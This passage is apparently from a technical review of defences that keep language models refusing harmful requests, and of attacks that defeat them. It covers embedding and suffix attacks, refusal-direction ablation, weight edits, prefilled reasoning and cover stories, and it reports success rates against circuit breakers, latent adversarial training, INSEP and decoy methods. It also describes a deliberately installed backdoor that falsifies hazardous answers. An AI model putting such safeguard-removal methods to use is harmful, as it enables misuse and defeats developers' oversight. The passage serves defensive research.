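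The clearest result is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues trained a language model to write attack prompts, using feedback on how well each prompt had worked. On HarmBench, the model succeeded against circuit breakers 100% of the time. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the model hadn't just learned to fool the judge. They deliberately put no tight limit on computation, so the result shows that the defence can be broken but not how much computation that takes.

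Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers as training against known attacks, which they say rarely protects against new ones. That description doesn't quite fit, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers, not attacks, but the result still counts against Zou and colleagues' claim that the defense is attack-independent. Nasr and colleagues say that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training, which they didn't test, does search for new attacks, but it looks for small changes to activations. A long conversation may produce larger changes, and the human testers' 75.4% success rate suggests that it often does.

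Both defences therefore stop most casual attempts and ready-made single-turn jailbreaks, but not someone willing to keep rewording a request for 15 minutes.

### Attackers who can inject vectors

In the original paper, embedding injection was the most successful attack on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, with a success rate of 9.6%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that rate suspiciously low. Work on other kinds of networks had shown that an attacker who can choose any input vector should succeed every time, so a low rate may mean the attack was badly tuned. They repeated the test with the same judge and a few changes to the attack.

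| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The first change is more revealing because it gave the attacker no extra attempts. The original attack started from a row of x's, and the models often produced the affirmative opening it targeted, then continued with more x's. The judge correctly scored these replies as harmless, but they reflected a flaw in the attack rather than the strength of the defence.

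The success rate rose to 100% partly because the attacker now had 20 chances per request. The judge doesn't seem to have inflated this figure. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies that it had scored as harmful and found one mistake, and they found three harmful replies among 20 that it had scored as harmless. Their attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the success rate can't show whether circuit breakers make the attack slower or the answers worse.

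There is some evidence that attacks on circuit breakers make the model's answers worse. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) note that a newer suffix attack has a high success rate against circuit breakers, but many of the replies start to stutter partway through and are mostly unusable. Success rates may therefore overstate what an attacker gains.

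Circuit breakers do better against changes that an attacker fixes in advance. Steering succeeded on only 8.7% of requests in the original tests on Llama-3, and Le and colleagues' graft of a single coordinate also failed. In both cases the attacker computed the change once and applied it to every prompt. Schwinn and Geisler instead optimised their vectors for each request against the defended model, which anyone who can inject vectors and compute gradients can do.

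Latent adversarial training seems weak even against fixed vectors. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, steering removed most refusals from the model trained this way. The training covers perturbations only up to a certain length, and an attacker with write access can use a longer one.

### Later versions

Simko and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of circuit breakers to the loss. In the earlier example, rerouting moved a harmful activation from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), which reduced the loss to zero. But the loss doesn't prevent a harmless request from also producing (−3, 4), in which case later layers can't distinguish the two. Different harmful requests can also be rerouted to different activations, so the model may still be able to give each a specific answer.

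Their replacement is a *triplet loss*, which compares two distances. For harmful text it is

L = max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the new one, p is the average of the new harmful activations, and m is a margin. If h′ is 2 away from p and 5 from h, and the margin is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, so training continues until h′ is at least 4 closer to p than to h. This gathers the harmful activations in one region, and a second triplet loss keeps harmless activations close to their original positions and away from that region. Simko and colleagues also borrow from latent adversarial training. They insert a small attack network at a random layer to generate harmful activations that resemble harmless ones, then train on those.

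They report that embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 5% of the time, down from 29%, and that a strong suffix attack's success rate fell from 14% to 0%. The 5% figure deserves the same suspicion as the original 9.6%, because an attacker who can choose any vector should still succeed eventually. The suffix result is more relevant to a hosted model, but it comes from one fixed attack, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to the defence.

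Some work on latent adversarial training aims to reduce the compute it needs. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) skips the inner search for harmful perturbations and adds random noise at sensitive layers for just 20 training steps, then blends the result with the original model to preserve its abilities. Training on random noise is less effective than training on a deliberate attack, because noise in thousands of dimensions rarely points in the most harmful direction. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) keeps the search but updates far fewer parameters.

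The inner search in Sheshadri and colleagues' method aims at one harmful reply per request, so the model may learn to resist only that kind of failure. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed target and reports that this exposes the model to a wider range of failures in training and improves its resistance to jailbreaks without making it less useful.

### Attackers who can change the weights

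Both defences change the weights, and further training can reverse those changes. Of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared, representation rerouting gave the best combination of forgetting and preserved ability. Accuracy on the four-option biology questions fell from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

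The evidence on latent adversarial training is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained "unlearned" models on just two examples of the forgotten material, repeated up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy for ordinary unlearning methods and 59.9% for the same methods with latent adversarial training. Che and colleagues found no benefit from adding it to one of the same unlearning methods in a different model. After the best tampering attack, accuracy was 64% with latent adversarial training and 57% without it.

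An attacker may not need harmful data to undo these defenses. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, on models of 6.9 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the suppressed biology knowledge. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could remove the protection by accident. Le and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the hidden ability in their circuit-broken models. The outcome probably depends on how much training the attacker does and on what data.

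Neither defence is reliable against someone who can edit the weights, but circuit breakers can still complement other protections. In *Deep Ignorance*, models pretrained on filtered data still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but they could answer when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, because the diversion doesn't depend on where the information comes from. An attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage got past every combination of defences in the study.

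## Hardening open-weight models against refusal removal

A company that releases a model's weights has to build in any protection before release. With a hosted model, it could filter requests, watch for misuse, close abusive accounts and fix weaknesses as people find them. It can't do any of this for copies that run on other people's machines, and it can't recall them. An attacker can edit a copy, test it, discard it and try again as often as they like.

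A hardened model's security depends on the best edit an attacker can find, which may be much more effective than a typical one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, deleted the refusal direction from one layer at a time in a protected version of Llama 3.1 8B. A randomly chosen edit made the model answer 4% of harmful requests, but for 73% of the requests, at least one of 96 edits worked.

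The company also has to keep the unprotected version private, since attackers would otherwise use it. Most researchers test their defences on public models such as Llama-3 8B, which stand in for unreleased models.

### Training refusal to survive the deletion

One approach, refusal feature adversarial training (*ReFAT*), deletes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. According to Young, it lowered the success rate of directional ablation on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%.

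*DeepRefusal*, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, deletes the direction at random places. During training, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − QM(r·h)r

Q is 0 or 1 for a whole layer, and M is 0 or 1 for each token at that layer. Each has a 50% chance of being 1, so training removes the component along r from about a quarter of the activations, and which activations are affected changes constantly. The model has to produce a refusal from the remaining signal. Xie and colleagues also start some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learns to refuse partway through.

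The table shows how often deleting the refusal direction made each model answer harmful requests, in percent. Ordinary refusal training used the same data as DeepRefusal.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 39.5 | 0.0 |

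DeepRefusal did best on all three models, but it left Llama-2 fairly exposed. The circuit-breaker defense for Llama-3 is also weaker than its result suggests, because the attack succeeded on 48.0% of requests when Xie and colleagues took the direction from the original model instead of the defended one. However, an attacker who has the original model could use it instead of attacking the defended copy.

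The protection depends heavily on how often training deletes the direction. In separate runs on Llama-3, the attack succeeded on 73.5% of requests when Q and M were 1 only 30% of the time, compared with 3.3% at the usual 50%. At 100% it never succeeded, but the model refused 49.5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 28.5%. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3's conversation quality score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 and its school mathematics score from 75.4% to 72.4%.

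Xie and colleagues compute the refusal direction once, before training. When they recomputed it throughout training, as ReFAT does, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of requests. The recomputed directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal, so the training was probably removing the wrong direction much of the time.

In *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART), Kuo and colleagues recompute the refusal direction for every layer and find the layer where the weight edit makes harmful answers most likely. They then update the model so that the edited copy becomes less likely to give those answers. On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also increased the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11%.

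*Extended refusal* instead trains the model on longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. Young reports that abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% without this training. The evidence is thin. Brugere and colleagues report in their survey of earlier work that the original evaluation covered three models and one kind of attack, and measured refusals rather than harmful answers.

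### Hiding the refusal direction

Abliteration depends on an estimate of the refusal direction, so a defender can also try to spoil the estimate. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces whatever a matrix W would write along r with a small random vector a, which he calls an alias. For a single direction, the edited matrix is

W̃ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

Suppose r is (1, 0), a is (0.01, −0.02), and the original matrix would write (4, 3). The component along r is 4, so the edited matrix writes (4, 3) + 4 × (−0.99, −0.02) = (0.04, 2.92). An attacker who averages such activations finds almost nothing along r. Later layers would also lose the signal, so Truong edits the matrices that read from the residual stream to keep their outputs as close as possible to the originals.

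The method, known as AMRA, seems to help, but it is hard to tell how much because Truong reports a score that rises with the model's tendency to refuse, rather than a refusal rate. After abliteration, the score on Llama-3 8B was 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it, compared with about 10 before the attack. On Gemma 2 9B, it was −1.3 with the defence and −16.0 without it, compared with about 7 before. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy in school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

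*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a much larger false one. It repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each neuron measures the activation's component along the refusal direction r and writes a vector perpendicular to r, whose length grows roughly with the square of that component.

In the two-number example, the average harmful activation was (6, 2) and the average harmless one was (2, 2). Suppose the decoy writes to a third number, adding about 36 to its harmful average and 4 to its harmless one. The difference in means changes from (4, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 32), which has a cosine of only 0.12 with the true refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong decoy limits how much the attacker's direction can overlap with the refusal direction.

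Removing the new direction can still weaken refusal even when the overlap is small. If the attacker removes it from the harmful activation (6, 4, 36), the first number falls to about 1.5, because the removed component is so large that even a small share of it makes up most of the first number. This may be why random perpendicular decoys reduced attack success on Llama-3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore needed to train the decoys against a simulated attack, so that deleting the direction changes the model's output as little as possible. The trained decoys reduced the success rate to 1.8%.

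The next table gives their comparison with other defences on Llama-3 8B, in percent. The automated attack tries 200 weight edits, and the table reports the result of the most successful one. RepBend is another training method that changes how a model represents harmful text.

| Defence | Standard ablation succeeds | Automated weight edit succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
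| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |
| Decoy directions | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

ReFAT almost completely blocks the deletion it trains against but provides almost no protection against the automated search. Resistance to one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others in the same family.

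Muhamed and colleagues also let an attacker delete a direction, estimate a new one from the altered model, and repeat this up to eight times. The attack's highest success rate was 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT, 65% against a version of their own method with more varied decoys, and 75% against circuit breakers. The decoys' main advantage is speed, since one optimisation run takes about two minutes on one GPU, while the trained defences take between one and 15 hours.

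### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

Brugere and colleagues object that most earlier defences leave harmful and harmless requests easy to separate, so an attacker can go back and compute another direction. Their own method, INSEP, reduces the separation itself. For each request they take the component p = r·h and define

d = (mean of harmful p − mean of harmless p)² / (variance of harmful p + variance of harmless p)

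In the earlier example, the two harmful activations had components of 5 and 7, and the two harmless ones had components of 1 and 3. The means are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, so d = 4²/2 = 8. Halving every activation would leave d at 8, because the squared gap between the means and the variances would both fall to a quarter of their original values. The model therefore can't satisfy the training objective by making its activations smaller. If training changed the components to 1 and 5 for harmful requests and 0 and 4 for harmless ones, d would fall to 1²/8, or 0.125.

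At each training step, the method draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart. It then updates a small set of added weights to make the two groups overlap more, and recomputes r every time, as an attacker would. Other terms in the objective train the model to repeat the original model's refusals, keep answering harmless requests as the original did, and refuse even after its response opens agreeably, as with "Sure, here is".

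INSEP removes the separation between harmful and harmless requests only along r, the direction that abliteration estimates, so the model can still distinguish them and refuse selectively. In Llama 3.2 1B, a random harmful prompt originally had a larger component along r than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about what chance would give. The two groups remained almost perfectly separable along a different direction, which takes the normal spread of the activations into account.

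An attacker could delete that other direction instead. Brugere and colleagues tested this and scored the replies for harm from 0 to 1. After the deletion, the original model scored 0.395 and the defended model scored 0.036. The defended model evidently still represents the difference between the two kinds of request, but its refusals don't depend on that direction.

### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

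In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues published the broadest comparison of such defences so far. They trained INSEP and six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They attacked every model with ordinary ablation, the corrected affine version, deletion of several directions found with a self-organising map, an automated search for weight edits, and a method that forces the reply to begin agreeably.

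Low harm was not enough for a good result. Each defence received the score

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. MMLU tests general knowledge. Because the score uses the lowest of the three behavioural measures, a defence can't make up for a poor result on one by doing well on the other two.

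Latent adversarial training would have ranked first on Llama 3.2 1B by harm alone, with a near-perfect average harm score of 0.003. But the trained model refused about 87% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Its composite score is therefore 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.309/0.467 = 0.087, far below the undefended model's 0.376.

The table gives averages over the base models, though AMRA's figures cover only seven of them. *Booster* is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The last column uses the attack that did the most harm to each model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would choose.

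| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average of attacks | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

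INSEP had the highest average composite score on every model, and the highest worst-case composite score on all but Mistral 7B, where circuit breakers did slightly better. AMRA had the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite score because it damaged some of the models. With AMRA, only 17% of Gemma 2 2B's replies addressed the question.

Surprisingly, models with ReFAT were more harmful than models with no defence in Brugere and colleagues' tests. In Muhamed and colleagues' test on Llama-3 8B, ReFAT reduced the success rate of ordinary ablation to 4.4%. Muhamed and colleagues used a publicly released ReFAT model, while Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence themselves using its published settings. ReFAT may work badly on other models, but the retraining could also have gone wrong.

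Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations each for INSEP and four other defences on Qwen2.5 7B. Tuning raised the composite score for circuit breakers from 0.459 to 0.763, still below the 0.864 that INSEP reached with its default settings. INSEP's first place therefore seems fairly safe for that model, but the gaps in the main table probably exaggerate its lead.

Brugere and colleagues also ranked their own method with a formula they designed, and some of the attacks were easier for INSEP to resist than they might have been. The attacks mostly estimated the refusal direction from prompts in the same public collections that INSEP used in training. This overlap may not matter much, since an attack on Llama 3.2 1B that used a separate collection also failed. The choice of token position mattered more. INSEP reduces the separation only at the last token of the prompt, and when the attacker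 could choose among the last five, the worst harm score on the same model rose to 0.328. Training at all five positions lowered it to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

The comparison didn't include attacks that use gradient descent to find a new direction in the defended model, a method Wollschläger and colleagues used on undefended models. Such an attack doesn't need the difference in means, so INSEP might offer much less protection against it. The main comparison also left out fine-tuning. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning gave a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence. None of the other defences made much difference either.

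### Defences built against fine-tuning

Some defences, including TAR, SEAM, RepNoise and Vaccine, are designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether such defences also stop abliteration. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and updates the model so that it still prefers refusals afterwards. SEAM pushes the gradient for harmful text to point away from the gradient for harmless text, so a training step towards harmful answers should make the model worse at everything else.

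The table shows attack success rates in percent on Llama 3.1 8B. One-tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and abliteration counted as successful on a request if any of the 96 single-layer edits worked.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
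| SEAM with ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

Abliteration still succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests against models protected by the four fine-tuning defences. This makes sense if the model can already produce the answers. These defences make it harder to train a model towards harmful behaviour, but abliteration deletes the refusal direction without any training.

ART has the opposite weakness. It reduced abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points but didn't help against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR preserved most of the benefit of each, and fine-tuning succeeded slightly less often than against TAR alone. But two thirds of harmful requests still succeeded after abliteration.

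The exact rates depend on the judge. When Kuo and colleagues tested TAR on the same model with requests from the same collection but a different judge, abliteration succeeded on 26% of them rather than 83%. SEAM's rate was high under both judges, at 98% and 73%. TAR may therefore protect better than the table suggests, but it also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

The attacker also doesn't need all 96 attempts. Kuo and colleagues used a separate set of requests to choose one edit in advance, then tested it on new requests from AdvBench, another public collection. The edit succeeded on 84% of the new requests against SEAM and 30% against TAR.

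### Letting refusal go and falsifying the answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model useless. Russinovich trains the model to refuse as usual when released, but to give fluent answers with a critical error once someone deletes the refusal direction. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong can't safely rely on any of them.

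To test whether training can tie a behaviour to the deletion, Russinovich taught Qwen3 14B to print a harmless marker in response to certain prompts. When he simulated the deletion during training, the finished model printed the marker in 0.55% of ordinary replies and 99.98% of replies after a real deletion. When he repeated the training without the simulated deletion, the marker appeared in 78.31% of ordinary replies and 0.14% of replies after a real deletion.

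To build the defence, he collected answers to hazardous chemical and biological questions from an attacked copy of each model, and had that copy rewrite each answer to include one critical error. He trained the original model on these rewritten answers while simulating the attack. He then repeatedly attacked the new model, sampled its answers, and trained it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

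Seven of the eight models met the criteria set in advance. A language model judged that, after an attack, 51% to 90% of these models' answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence. For the eighth model, Qwen3.5 9B, the figure was 20%.

The falsified answers also persisted after further training aimed only at compliance. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3 14B for detailed, direct answers, without checking whether they were correct. The most extensive version of this training removed the refusals, but 53% of the answers to new requests still had a critical error.

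An attacker can get more reliable answers by asking the same question many times, because correct details may recur while errors vary. Russinovich combined 64 answers to each of 24 prompts by taking the most common value for each critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for two prompts on Qwen3 14B, six on Gemma 4 31B and 15 on Qwen3.5 27B. The defence makes a single answer unreliable on all seven models, but on some it only modestly delays an attacker who asks repeatedly. It also doesn't protect against prompt jailbreaks, which leave the model in its released state, or against someone who has a clean copy of the model for comparison.

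Giving false answers creates risks that refusing doesn't. Even a procedure that fails could hurt the person following it or people nearby. Russinovich acknowledges that safe deployment would require checking the false answers much more closely than he did. People also remove refusals for legitimate reasons, such as measuring what a model knows, and an evaluator unaware of the defence could seriously underestimate the model's abilities. Technically, the defence is a backdoor that the developer installs on purpose, with the removal of refusal as its trigger.

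### Whether newer models are harder to edit

If developers were already using such defences, or had improved their safety training in other ways, newer models might resist abliteration better. One developer, whose editing method uses optimisation, claimed that deleting directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. His method adjusts each targeted matrix, without looking for a direction, so that outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while outputs for harmless requests stay the same.

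Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases. Two pairs were Qwen models, one of about 30 billion parameters and one much smaller, and the other three were one each from the Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. The newer releases included Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Every method had the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the probabilities of the first token. An automated judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

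The share of refusals that survived direction-based methods was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher in the newer model of each pair than in the older one. For the optimisation-based method, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. The optimisation-based method lost less of its effectiveness than the direction-based ones on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, as its developer would expect. It seemed to lose more in one Qwen pair and about as much in the other two pairs.

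Of these differences, only the increase for direction-based methods on OLMo was clearly larger than the variation Young would expect between repeated runs. The apparent increase on Gemma came from a set of prompts about malicious code and reversed on the public test collections. Young ran the optimisation-based method only once per model, so its results are especially uncertain.

The test measures how much refusal remains after a fixed search, so an attacker with more time might do better. It also doesn't show why a newer model resists. A release can differ from its predecessor in its architecture, in how readily it refused before the edit, and in how far later layers compensate for a deleted component. A newer model may therefore keep more refusals even if its developer did nothing to harden it.

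### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Every method described so far leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights and tries to control what the model does with it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the knowledge itself. The most direct way is to keep it out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did in 2025 for hazardous biology.

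Abliteration can make a filtered model willing to answer, but it can't supply the missing facts. In ordinary models, too, compliance can rise much more than capability. Young cites a study in which deleting one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Filtering the training data also makes fine-tuning attacks harder. A small number of harmful examples can be enough to remove refusals from an unfiltered model, because it can already produce the harmful answers. With a filtered model, the attacker also has to teach the missing subject, which takes suitable material and more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text wasn't enough to restore the missing knowledge.

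Filtering training data can't stop an attacker who has the right documents from putting them in the prompt. Circuit breakers help against this only until the attacker fine-tunes the model. The experiments also used fairly small models, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing material from the general science it had learned.

Filtering also does little against harms that need no specialised knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive business letter can probably write a scam email, and much of what helps a programmer fix a security flaw would help an attacker exploit it. Removing everything relevant to such misuse would make the model worse at legitimate work, so an open-weight model still depends on refusals to guard against it.

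As Russinovich points out, filtering can't protect a model that has already been pretrained, whereas a developer can add decoys or INSEP to a finished model shortly before release. Developers can also combine the two approaches, and other changes to pretraining may strengthen refusal itself. Young cites work on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version with the full set of pretraining safety measures was the most resistant to abliteration.

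## Who can reach the internals of open and hosted models

Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Users of a hosted model usually can't reach its internals, but some of the provider's staff can, and the company that owns the machines may be able to as well. The table compares eight kinds of access. An *API customer* is a developer whose software sends requests to the model directly, and a *cloud operator* is the company that owns the machines the provider runs the model on.

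| Who | Can read | Can write | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Replies | Text, often images or sound | Log and filter requests, suspend the account |
| API customer | Replies, sometimes token probabilities | Text and system prompts; on some services also the start of the reply, steering settings or input vectors | The same, and switch off a feature |
| Fine-tuning customer | Replies, training statistics | The weights of a private copy, indirectly, through training examples | Screen the examples, test and monitor the copy, delete it |
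| Outside researcher with activation access | Activations for chosen prompts | Nothing, or activations, depending on the interface | Log queries and end the access, but not recall recorded activations |
| Cloud operator | Potentially everything in the machines' memory | Potentially the same | Encrypt memory, audit, move to another operator, but not erase copies |
| Insider | Up to the full weights, depending on the job | The same | Limit and log access, require a second person's approval, withdraw credentials |
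| Thief of the weights | All internals of the stolen copy | All internals of the stolen copy | Perhaps detect the theft, but not undo it |
| Downloader | All internals | All internals | Nothing on private machines |

The table shows what each kind of access allows, not how often anyone abuses it. Anyone who uses read access to record a model's activations may also hold its users' text in another form. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments on small models, a search that used a copy of the weights recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations.

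Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads an open model, but a company that expects to keep its weights private has little reason to harden them against editing. The stolen model may also be more capable than any whose weights the company would have released.

### Modified copies of open models

Most public evidence of real use concerns people who download models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, counted 8,159 models in September with "abliterated" in their names. One count uses tags and the other uses names, so they don't show how fast the number is growing.

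Neither figure measures how many people use these models. One original can appear many times, because people publish edited copies in several file formats and then edit those copies again. Many of the originals may also be too weak to help with anything dangerous. But the counts exclude every copy that someone edited and kept private.

Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model edited to remove refusals doesn't clearly fall under that rule, since the edit alone doesn't mean the model was designed for attacks. In early October, the platform took down a copy of a recent open model that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that others with similar descriptions were still available in November, and the company didn't explain why it had treated them differently. Taking a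 model down has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

The people Stokel-Walker interviewed disagreed about how much hosting matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thought mass distribution made the problem worse. The developer of one editing tool replied that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose work led to abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn".

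Woodward's distinction seems right for people without technical skills. Having to rent hardware, run an edit and check the result is a small but real obstacle for them, and a finished download removes it. The platform's policy probably makes little difference to an experienced group.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells access to competing hosted models. Anthropic ran each technique 50 times, and Vonk (2026) gives the results for each in *Open weights, no brakes*.

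| Technique | Access it needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Same technique on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the attack is an authorised exercise | Text | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had decided to comply | Control over the start of the reply | 92% | Anthropic's API doesn't allow it |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | Customers don't have the weights |

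With 50 runs, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The 100% figure is also inexact, because a technique that works 94% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 50 runs. The order of the three results is still fairly secure, at least between the cover story and the other two.

By Vonk's account, the weight edit took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Even $1,200 is far more than the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, but it is still cheap for an organised group. Before the edit, the model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 2% to 12%, and its score on science questions didn't fall. The maker of one edited copy on Hugging Face claims a refusal rate of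 7.5%.

Fasano and colleagues contrast these results with their own models, on which the same attacks failed. Only the cover story tests how Claude responds. The other two attacks failed because customers can't write the start of Claude's reasoning or edit its weights, so the comparison mostly measures what customers can access. Anthropic could have edited a private copy of Claude to see whether its refusals survive, and the experiments on other models suggest that many of those refusals wouldn't.

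The comparison is still fair, because an attacker faces the whole service and not just the weights. But Claude's advantage would largely disappear if someone stole the model. While the weights stay private, the provider can also keep repairing its safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, invites security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards of its Fable 5 model. Z.ai can make similar repairs to its own service, but not to copies that other people run.

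Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and that the analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Fasano and colleagues describe the release as "without meaningful safeguards", which leaves out some of what Z.ai did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with selected security partners. The delay may have helped those partners, but it couldn't make the model's refusals permanent.

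### How far open models are behind

Removing an open model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, so the danger depends on what it could already do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on computer attacks. It tested them on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model has to break into without help.

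On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model just under seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models seem to be catching up. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre CAISI, matches the model's cyber abilities to the same closed model as AISI did on the short tasks.

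AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The institute also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be a little smaller. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model tested, occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again.

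The gap gives defenders roughly four to seven months to fix flaws before attackers can look for them with a model nobody monitors.

GLM-5.3 seems to fit the same pattern. Vonk reports that it built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before Vonk's analysis and given only selected users access to it.

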